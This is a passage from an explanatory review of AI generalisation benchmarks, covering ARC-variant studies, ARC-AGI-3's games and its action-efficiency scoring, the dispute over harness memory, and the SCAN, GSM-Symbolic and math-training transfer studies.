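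The results are more telling when a model had written a program that solved the puzzle's demonstrations and test grid. In the paper's pooled counts for these cases, the five models still failed to invent a valid new example 16% of the time and to work backwards from an output 10% of the time. Beger, Yi and Mitchell describe this as models contradicting a rule they have correctly formalised. The answers do contradict that rule, but each task took place in a new conversation. The model couldn't see its earlier program and had to infer the rule again, so it may have settled on a different one.

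Developers have trained some of these models on the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, which makes the puzzles easier for those models, so the team wrote 50 new ones. Ordinary scores on the new puzzles ranged from 17% to 64%, while scores for all five tasks together ranged from 1% to 8%. A colleague of each puzzle's author had to solve it before the team included it, but the study didn't measure how well people do on the five tasks, so we can't say how much of the drop is specific to AI systems.

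The models in this study date from early 2026 and mostly ran at low reasoning effort. That setting probably affected their scores, because Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tasks on 37.6% of the training puzzles when it could reason before answering and on 21.8% when it couldn't. The study doesn't include GPT-6 or its successors.

### Bringing a puzzle back with a new grid

PotARCin supplies the demonstrations every time, so it can't show whether a system remembers a rule later. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests this by repeating puzzles. Its main experiment uses 25 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, each of which appears eight times in a stream of 200 rounds. Half of the gaps between appearances are five rounds or fewer, and the longest is 141. A program generates a new input for each appearance, so a system can reuse a remembered rule but not a remembered answer.

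In each round, the system sees the input grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, but no demonstrations. It has a budget of 16 points and can request up to eight demonstrations, each of which uses one point. Each wrong answer also uses a point, and the round ends after eight wrong answers. Failing the round uses the whole budget. A system that requests three demonstrations and makes one mistake before it succeeds has used 4 points, or 25%. A system that remembers the rule can answer without using any points.

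After the stream, the researchers freeze whatever the system has stored or learned and give it two tests. One has 100 fresh grids from the 25 familiar puzzles, and the other has 100 puzzles that weren't in the stream. They compare the system's spending with that of the same system starting from nothing:

> share saved = (spending from nothing − spending after the stream) / spending from nothing

If a system would use 40% of its budget starting from scratch but uses 10% after the stream, it has saved 75%. A saving on the familiar puzzles shows that it kept something useful about them, while a saving on the new ones shows that it became better at solving puzzles in general.

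These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model:

| What the system keeps | Saved on familiar puzzles | Saved on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations it bought | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each puzzle | 65% | 3% |
| Its own notes, in an agent harness | −1% | −1% |
| A stronger model's notes, with expert guidance, in the harness | 34% | nothing measurable |
| Weights trained to imitate the stronger model, in the harness | 57% | 29% |

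The harness's notes did worse than replaying old demonstrations, including for the stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which saved 25% on familiar puzzles with its own notes and 44% with stored demonstrations. This was partly because the harness showed GLM only six notes per session and picked them before the puzzle appeared. GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle, but it saw the right one on just 40 of 154 return visits.

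OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna showed no measurable savings in any of three harnesses with their normal instructions. The researchers then added guidance to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, store it and reuse it. GPT-6 Luna's savings rose to between 62% and 72%, and GLM's rose to 74%. Both models could clearly use a stored rule, but they lacked either the judgment to store the right thing or a harness that would retrieve it at the right time.

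None of this helped with new puzzles. A program that solves one puzzle can be reused on every grid of that puzzle, but not on other puzzles. A library of 160 basic operations is enough to build the rules of all 400 training puzzles, so a system could in principle have stored the operations that kept recurring, but none of the systems that kept notes or programs did so.

Training the weights was the exception. Part of Qwen's 29% saving came from learning to operate the harness, since the untrained model solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles inside the harness and 31 outside it. After training, it solved between 47 and 52, so it had also become better at the puzzles themselves. But the method depends on a stronger teacher, and the researchers failed to train Qwen without one.

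These models are recent but mostly small, and Lenton and colleagues leave open whether the largest ones would need so much guidance. The difficulty also arises outside grid puzzles, in work such as form-filling and data analysis. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best method for having agents write reusable instructions for such work closed only about 45% of the gap to instructions written by people.

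### Whether grids test concepts or only perception

A system could pass every test in this section and still have shown only that it can handle patterns in space. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) make this objection in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. They distinguish perceptual abstraction, such as seeing that two differently drawn shapes are both triangles, from conceptual abstraction, which deals with ideas that needn't have a visual form, and they consider ARC a test of the perceptual kind.

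They also point out that there is still no evidence that ARC scores track fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. They object to leaving out language, which people use to state hypotheses and argue about evidence. Their own benchmark consists of logical proofs.

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) attributes the gap between people and models on ARC mainly to perception, and notes that people find a puzzle far harder when they see it as a string of text. The ConceptARC results with pictures partly support this, since the models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid. Poor perception doesn't explain every failure, though, because a model that sorts colours by their code numbers has read the grid correctly.

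The usual defence of grid puzzles is that the grids are only a medium for abstract concepts. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as idealised situations that can express such concepts in unlimited variations. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) describes the core of abstract reasoning as finding a general rule from a few examples and applying it flexibly to new cases. By that standard, finding the odd one out is much the same task in a coloured grid as in a list of invoices.

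The best evidence for this defence comes from *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026), which presents 200 grid puzzles about everyday objects and physical processes. In one, ice cells that touch hot water melt, and both the ice and the hot water become cold water, with the total number of cells unchanged. The rule looks arbitrary until the solver thinks of melting. Undergraduates got 58% of their answers right in one attempt. They also had to say what they thought the puzzle depicted, and those who gave a valid analogy were more likely to solve it (a moderate correlation of 0.39).

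GPT-5.2 did best of the four models tested, solving 48% of the puzzles at least once in twelve attempts. On puzzles about pulleys, Gemini 3 Pro identified the analogy every time and solved 67%, while GPT-5.2 never identified it and solved none. The study doesn't cover any models from 2026.

ARCANA shows that a grid puzzle can represent a concept from outside the grid, but not that the ARC-AGI puzzles do. Chen and colleagues themselves say that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 mostly involve surface features such as colour, shape and position, and rarely involve analogies to the real world. Even in ARCANA, a solver can sometimes do without the concept. One puzzle represents Kepler's law of planetary motion, but a solver only needs to notice that a coloured area stays the same size. The objection is therefore weak against using grids, but much stronger against treating an ARC-AGI score as a measure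 of abstraction in general.

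## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. A player gets no demonstrations and learns how each game works by playing it. In a grid puzzle, by contrast, the designer chooses the demonstrations and the solver only has to work out the rule behind them. ARC-AGI-3 scores the first attempt, whereas earlier tests on games, such as those for the Atari console, usually let a system practise on the game before scoring it.

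The games ARC Prize describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) are played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn the player takes one action from a short list that varies by game: up to five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. An AI system is in effect told only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and that it should reply with its next action. It isn't told what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are or what counts as winning.

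In BP35, a public game, one key moves the player's piece left if the next cell is clear. Gravity can pull upwards, and clicking on a green support removes it. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games. One BP35 player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried to use it, and gave up the idea when the object didn't work that way.

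A player therefore has to infer a rule and also choose which experiments to try, guess the goal, and plan a route to it. A bad experiment can set them back.

### How ARC Prize built the games

ARC Prize set up its own game studio. Each game began as a written concept, became a prototype that the team played, and then went to paid outside testers. The games assume only the same Core Knowledge as the grid puzzles. The designers left out numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has a four-character code instead of a title, because a title might give away the goal.

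Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine mechanics the player has already met.

ARC Prize checked that the games differed from one another by comparing the programs needed to solve them. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. For example, two games that each needed 200 lines of code would probably be too alike if a single program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both.

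That check doesn't detect resemblance to games outside the set. The designers tried to avoid existing games, but Liu and colleagues found that one AI agent compared a public game to peg solitaire and another interpreted a different game as Lights Out, a puzzle about switching off a grid of lamps. A player who knows those puzzles doesn't have to discover everything.

ARC Prize also ran programs that pressed keys at random, for up to a million steps, to make sure nobody could get through the later levels by luck. It allowed random play to win at most once in 10,000 tries, except on tutorial levels. On the first level of one public game, ls20, random play wins once in 355 tries.

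The games are divided into the same three kinds of set as the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. This time ARC Prize made the games in the two hidden sets out-of-distribution, so their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games.

ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier for both people and AI, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's account, though this is only one model.

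### How people did

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Testers had one attempt at each game but could restart the level they were on. Staff asked them to finish a game after 20 minutes and stopped the attempt after 30. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level.

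ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games rests on this rule. As with ARC-AGI-2, the figure describes how the designers selected the tasks, and an individual does much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists plays and solves for every public game, which total 145 solves in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished BP35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the scale used for AI systems.

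### Scoring by the number of actions

That scale is Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). It compares how many actions a system and a human needed on each level. An action is a turn that affects the game, so reasoning and calls to other software do not count.

For each level, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the system took:

> level score = [ min(1.15, h / a) ]²

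An uncompleted level scores zero. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A game's score is the smaller of two quantities:

> (sum of weights of completed levels) / (sum of all weights)
>
> (sum of weight × level score) / (sum of all weights)

The total score is the average over all games.

The baseline is based only on people who completed the level on their first run. ARC Prize ranks them by number of actions and takes the upper median, which is third place when there are four or five finishers.

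Here is a worked example for a game with five levels. (Real games have more, but ARC Prize uses five in its own illustrations.)

| Level and weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | failed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.5 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 5.5/15, or 36.7%. This system would have scored 80% on a benchmark that counted only completed levels.

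Much of the difference comes from squaring. Without it, levels 2 and 4 would score 0.5 each and the game would score 46.7%. ARC Prize considered half credit too generous for a system that needed twice as many actions as a person. Squaring penalises trial and error much more heavily, so a system that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for the level. The weights also matter because they give the last level five times the influence of the tutorial.

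The limit based on completed levels is 10/15, or 66.7%, and has no effect here because the system scores well below it. The limit exists because level scores can exceed 1. Without it, a system could make up for failing the hardest level by being very fast on the others.

The 1.15 in the formula is a cap that limits how much a shortcut can raise a level's score. Without it, a system that found a trick to complete a 20-action level in two actions would score 10 squared, or 100, on that level, which would far outweigh its scores on the game's other levels.

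ARC Prize's description of this cap doesn't match its formula. The paper and the scoring documentation both give the maximum score for a level as 115%, but the published equation caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives 1.3225, or about 132%. The discrepancy can affect a system's score only if it beats the human baseline on at least one level. Suppose a system gets the maximum on levels 1 to 4 and takes twice the human number of actions on level 5. It would score 96.5% under the published equation, but 85% if level scores were capped at 115%.

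ARC Prize also limits the number of actions, because testing a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A run stops when the system has used five times the human baseline on a level. In the example, the system would have had 200 actions to finish level 5. Levels come in a fixed order, so a system that runs out of actions on level 2 can't try the later levels, which carry most of the weight. ARC Prize calls the limit's effect on scores negligible, but this is true only for the level where the run stops, which would have earned less than 4% anyway.

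At launch the baseline was stricter. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize used the second-best of ten first-time players and left out the best as an outlier. ARC Prize replaced this with the median in April 2026, after nearly a million plays of the public games. It had found at least one level where an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution, so one lucky player could set a baseline that others had no fair chance of matching. It also raised the cap from 100% to 115%, because players who beat the baseline on almost every level were losing their perfect score over one slow level. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

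The online commenter momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", arguing that the scoring guarantees people a high mark, penalises anything below it and hides anything above it. The first part is a fair criticism of the headline, since most plays of the public games ended without a solve. But it doesn't explain the whole gap between people and early AI systems, because OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the same scale.

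### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The leading models scored close to zero when ARC-AGI-3 launched. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the four models in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, at 0.5%. The table shows how quickly scores then rose on the semi-private games. The last column covers tests with software that uses the provider's own features for managing a model's memory.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard setup | With the provider's features |
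|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The figures in the December rows come from Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December and from ARC Prize's own table of scores. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without naming the setup. Fable scored 81.2% in the standard setup, so the higher figure presumably comes from a test with Anthropic's features.

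Claude Opus 5 was the first model to score well above 10%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed this to better logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan with less help. Opus 5 also rewrote some of the games as algebra and solved five games that no model had solved before.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a shorthand for each game to record the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it still had to make. With OpenAI's memory features and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

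That result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. Instead, the leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person. Judging by these games, the best models of late 2026 need no more experience than people do to learn a small, self-contained world.

GPT-6 may have closed the gap between scores on ARC-AGI-2's grids and ARC-AGI-3's games, but most models have not. For smaller and cheaper models, the gap is as wide as it was for GPT-5.6. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% in October.

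### The dispute over memory between moves

In July, OpenAI argued that ARC Prize's harness accounted for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The model reasons privately before each move. The harness kept the model's moves and brief notes but deleted this reasoning afterwards, so the model had to interpret the game afresh every turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see roughly the last 40 screens. A level can take dozens of moves, so the model would soon lose anything it had noticed on the first few levels unless it was in the notes.

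OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it tests every model the same way, without provider-specific settings. The foundation had already argued against special harnesses at launch. It wants to measure how a model handles an unfamiliar task, not how much human ingenuity went into preparing the model, and it expects a truly general system to manage without such help.

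ARC Prize also had evidence that tailored harnesses don't generalise. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried them on public games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

But that evidence is about harnesses designed with particular games in mind. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves isn't specific to any game, and ChatGPT users get it by default. ARC Prize's human testers could also remember what they were thinking a move earlier. OpenAI had the better argument on this point, and 7.8% was probably a poor estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do in normal use.

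As a compromise, ARC Prize now reports two scores. One comes from the standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, so that models can be compared like for like. The other comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the provider's memory features and is closer to the way people use the model.

For GPT-6 Astra, the choice of harness mattered more than how long the model thought:

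| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences in the last column may be due to chance. OpenAI's explanation doesn't seem to fully explain the first row. A model with reasoning turned off should have little private reasoning to keep, yet its score rose by more than 60 points. Most of that gain probably came from the way the second harness stores the rest of the history.

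The model and the harness both improved the result, and neither would have reached 99.9% alone. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the harness for the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of memory feature in OpenAI's test and scored only 38.3%, though that test used the public games. OpenAI's best score in the standard setup also rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

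The harness also affects which model scores highest. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by about two with the providers' features. Gemini 4 Argon is more than 30 points behind Fable in the standard harness and level with it with the providers' features.

### Why scores on the public games count for less

Other systems had reached nearly 100% before Astra did, but on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues presented Schema, a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. In July 2026 they reported scores of 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the same games in ARC Prize's standard test.

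The approach is interesting and resembles what Astra later did in its notes. The score is weaker evidence, because anyone can study the public games while building a harness, and these games don't cover all the mechanics in the private ones. ARC Prize demonstrated the problem by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying recorded human moves.

Zeng and colleagues also reran any game on which their system scored below 80, using a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. This departs from measuring a first encounter, even if the second model started with no memory of the first attempt.

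ARC Prize lists public-set scores on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, not its official leaderboard. Developers report their own results there, and ARC Prize rarely checks them.

 Academics often have no alternative to the public games, because the private ones are closed to general research use, as *Schema* (2026) points out.

### The contest for open systems

The ARC-AGI-3 contest uses private games and runs offline, like the contest on the grids. Its winners therefore give a better idea of what an openly available system can do on games its developers haven't seen.

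ARC Prize held a trial contest in the summer of 2025 with three public and three hidden games. The company Tufa Labs won with a score of 12.58%. Its entry was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen and chose those actions. The runner-up, with 6.71%, built a map of the screens it had visited. Both entries essentially searched for a winning sequence, which takes a lot of actions.

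By 2026, contestants were using language models. Frieder, whose grid-puzzle entry used coding agents, adapted the same open model for the games. The agent plays a few moves to test an idea about the rules. It then saves to files what it has confirmed, what it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing, so that it still has them when the conversation grows too long for the model to read. The system doesn't train any weights on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, with one graphics card and nine hours for the whole run.

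Tufa Labs won again in December 2026, with 72.56%. Fields Model, which won on ARC-AGI-2, came second. According to Faisal, no one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize for the games.

### What an action count leaves out

RHAE is a direct measure of sample efficiency, but it counts only one kind of experience and starts counting at the first move.

RHAE counts only the moves a system makes. A system could make ten moves, work out the rules and consider thousands of possible continuations before playing the best one, and the extra computation would not affect its score. The best Astra run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. All the published Astra runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

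The scoring also doesn't penalise a system for what it learned before the test, though Chollet's formula would. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems that developers have prepared specially for the benchmark, but it can't easily tell whether a commercial model has been, since outsiders don't see the full training data. Some of the rise between July and September may have come from practice on similar games. Because the private games are varied, such practice helps less than it did with the grids, but it probably still helps.

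People bring prior knowledge too. Liu and colleagues found that players compared a game to something familiar in 26% of 144 successful human playthroughs and 22% of 119 successful AI playthroughs.

The number of actions also doesn't measure how a player learned. In the same study, half of the human playthroughs included a rough account of a mechanism, such as "the enemy follows me", without exact distances or timing, compared with only 14% of the AI playthroughs. People also explored without a particular hypothesis more often than the AI systems did. These differences suggest that two players with the same score may have learned the game quite differently. The evidence is tentative at best, because the people spoke aloud while the AI systems left written records, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling.

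Finally, the caps hide differences at the top. Astra's large lead over the human baseline barely affects its score, because no game can score above 100%. A system can also get a perfect total without matching people on every level, because the change in April lets fast levels compensate for a slow one.

### After saturation

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the 99.9% score as saturating ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize agreed that the model had saturated the benchmark, and called it a step change in what leading models can do. But it had said from the start that saturation wouldn't prove that a system has general intelligence, and it didn't claim that Astra has it, because the games are small worlds with fixed rules. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end, while much of what people do at work has neither property.

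The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, reached a similar verdict in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the model impressive and welcomed its use of explicit symbolic models of the games. He thought the main open question was how robust that ability is, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 results can't show whether he is right, because every game in the set is closed.

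ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require a system to create new ideas as well as apply known ones. In September the foundation was also considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves. Invention and self-improvement would both be harder to score than a game with a definite end, where a program can check whether the player has won.

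## Training in one domain and testing in another

ARC Prize controls its puzzles and games, but not what a model learned before being tested on them. Some researchers try to control both by choosing what a system trains on, then testing it on something that differs from the training in a known way. The difference can be as small as new numbers in a familiar arithmetic problem or as large as a programming language with almost no public code.

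### New combinations of known words

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether neural networks could recombine words they had already learned. Their dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands that use 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. For instance, "jump left and walk twice" becomes LTURN JUMP WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which were then standard for machine translation, from random weights, so the networks learned only from the SCAN commands in their training set.

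The researchers withheld different commands in each experiment and tested the networks on those:

| Commands withheld for the test | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Every combination that includes "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions (training stopped at 22) | 20.8% |
| Every combination that includes "jump" | 1.2% |

In the "jump" experiment, the training data contained "jump" on its own thousands of times, along with "walk twice", "run opposite left" and every other combination of the remaining verbs. A person who knew all that would have no trouble with "jump twice", but the networks almost always failed. They did much better with "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also appeared in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump".

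A few examples helped less than one might expect. With eight different "jump" combinations in the training set, accuracy on the rest was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. Someone who had grasped the rule wouldn't need any of these examples. Lake and Baroni suspected that this weakness helps explain why neural networks need so much training data.

The "jump" test is arguably unfair, since nothing in the training set shows that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni conceded that this similarity might be too hard for a network to work out, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up that addressed part of the objection. The networks saw "jump", "around" and "right" in other combinations and only had to put them together as "jump around right", but they still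 didn't learn the rule.

Researchers first improved the scores by changing the network. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) described a design that did much better than other recurrent networks. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google reached at least 99% accuracy on every version of SCAN, including the one with long action sequences. They gave a large language model 14 examples and had it break each command into shorter ones. But that model had been trained on a large part of the web, where "jump" appears in many kinds of sentences, so the result doesn't answer Lake and Baroni's question, which was about a learner that had seen the word only on its own.

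### The same sums with new names and numbers

Researchers can't choose the training data for web-trained models, but they can change questions a model has probably seen. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They generated 50 variants from each template. They also made harder versions with extra steps, and a version with an added clause that doesn't affect the answer.

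These are four of the 25 models they tested:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra steps | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. An irrelevant clause adds that five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

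Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models probably can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. The evidence for this is much weaker than it looks in the table, and the reasons differ by column.

The drop in scores when names and numbers are changed is small enough that chance could explain some of it. On 100 questions, a model that is right 87% of the time can easily score six points higher or lower by chance. Desi Ivanova and colleagues raised this problem in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). Mirzadeh and colleagues agreed that their results would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They also wrote that every model's score dropped, but in their full results Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 74.0% on the original questions and 74.6% on the variants.

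Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change in performance. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation except that the models were repeating learned patterns. The evidence for a claim about language models in general now comes from a handful of small models, though a drop that isn't significant may still be real and the study leaves out commercial models.

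The drop in accuracy from adding supposedly irrelevant clauses is far too large to be chance, but there is a dispute about whether the clauses are irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, hadn't released its questions, so Opus wrote 945 new ones, which lowered accuracy by similar amounts. GPT-5.5 then picked out the 117 added clauses that it judged could not reasonably affect the answer. On the questions with those clauses, accuracy fell by at most two points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

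GPT-4o was the same version that Apple had tested, so progress since 2024 can't explain its recovery. But the filter may have removed the tempting clauses along with the ambiguous ones, leaving those that are easy to ignore. When Opus did the filtering, it kept about three times as many clauses, and the drop still disappeared. Some of Apple's published examples aren't ambiguous. In one, a question about what a shopper should pay now mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off. The 2024 models did make real mistakes of this kind, but probably far fewer than the headline figures imply, and there is no good evidence that leading models still make them often.

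### From mathematics to other subjects

Changing the numbers in a problem tests whether a model can still solve it when only superficial details change. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on mathematics makes a model better at anything else. Developers have put a lot of effort into mathematics, partly because a program can check the answers, so it matters whether the training also helps in other domains.

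They compared more than 20 open models, all tuned for reasoning, on twelve tests in three groups:

- **Mathematics:** two years of the AIME competition, MATH500 and OlympiadBench.
- **Other reasoning:** science questions (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and medical exams (HeadQA).
- **Non-reasoning:** conversation (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions (IFEval) and spotting made-up claims (HaluEval).

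Their transfer index compares a model's improvement in one of the last two groups with its improvement in mathematics:

> gain in a group = average over its tests of (score after − score before) / score before
>
> transfer index = 100 × gain in the other group / gain in mathematics

An index of 50 means the other group improved half as much as mathematics, in relative terms. A negative index means the model got worse at the other group while it got better at mathematics.

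Most of the models that were good at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other subjects. The best predictor of transfer was the training method. Some developers used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, usually from a stronger model, and others used reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct final answer. The models trained by reinforcement learning had consistently higher transfer indices, while the fine-tuned models often scored below zero on the non-reasoning tests.

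These models also differed in size, design and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison using one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and one set of maths problems. They fine-tuned one copy on long solutions from a larger Qwen model and another on its short ones, keeping only solutions with correct answers. They trained a third copy with reinforcement learning, using only the final answers to the problems.

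The figures below follow from the individual test scores in the paper:

| | Before | Fine-tuned, long solutions | Fine-tuned, short solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 44.1% | 51.0% |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 29.0% | 53.2% |
| Index, other reasoning | — | 86 | 742 | 84 |
| Index, non-reasoning | — | −41 | −250 | 29 |

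Some of the paper's published averages and indices don't match its own scores and formula. The paper gives 60.0% as the reinforcement-learning average for other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0%. It also gives indices of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for fine-tuning on long solutions, but its formula produces 84 and 86, which puts fine-tuning slightly ahead.

This is partly an artefact of the index, which divides by the starting score and so exaggerates gains on tests where the model began close to zero. The base model scored only 10.7% on ACPBench, and all three kinds of training raised that to between 65% and 69%. Because the gains were so similar, they probably came more from learning to answer in a usable form than from learning anything about mathematics. Without ACPBench, the index for other reasoning is 15 for reinforcement learning and about −1 for fine-tuning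 on long solutions. The figure of 742 comes from dividing by a very small number, because the model trained on short solutions barely improved at mathematics.

The gain from reinforcement learning on non-reasoning tests needs a similar adjustment, because most of it comes from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without CoQA, the index falls from 29 to about 5. The harm from fine-tuning is much clearer. After fine-tuning on long solutions, the model's score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, and its HaluEval score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Part of the HaluEval drop may also be due to format, since the test requires yes-or-no judgements and 2.3% is far worse than guessing.

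With those corrections, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised science and programming scores by 15.1 and 10.9 percentage points and left the other skills roughly unchanged. Fine-tuning on someone else's solutions made those other skills worse. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal activity and choice of words less than fine-tuning did, as one would expect, since the model was practising on text it had written itself.

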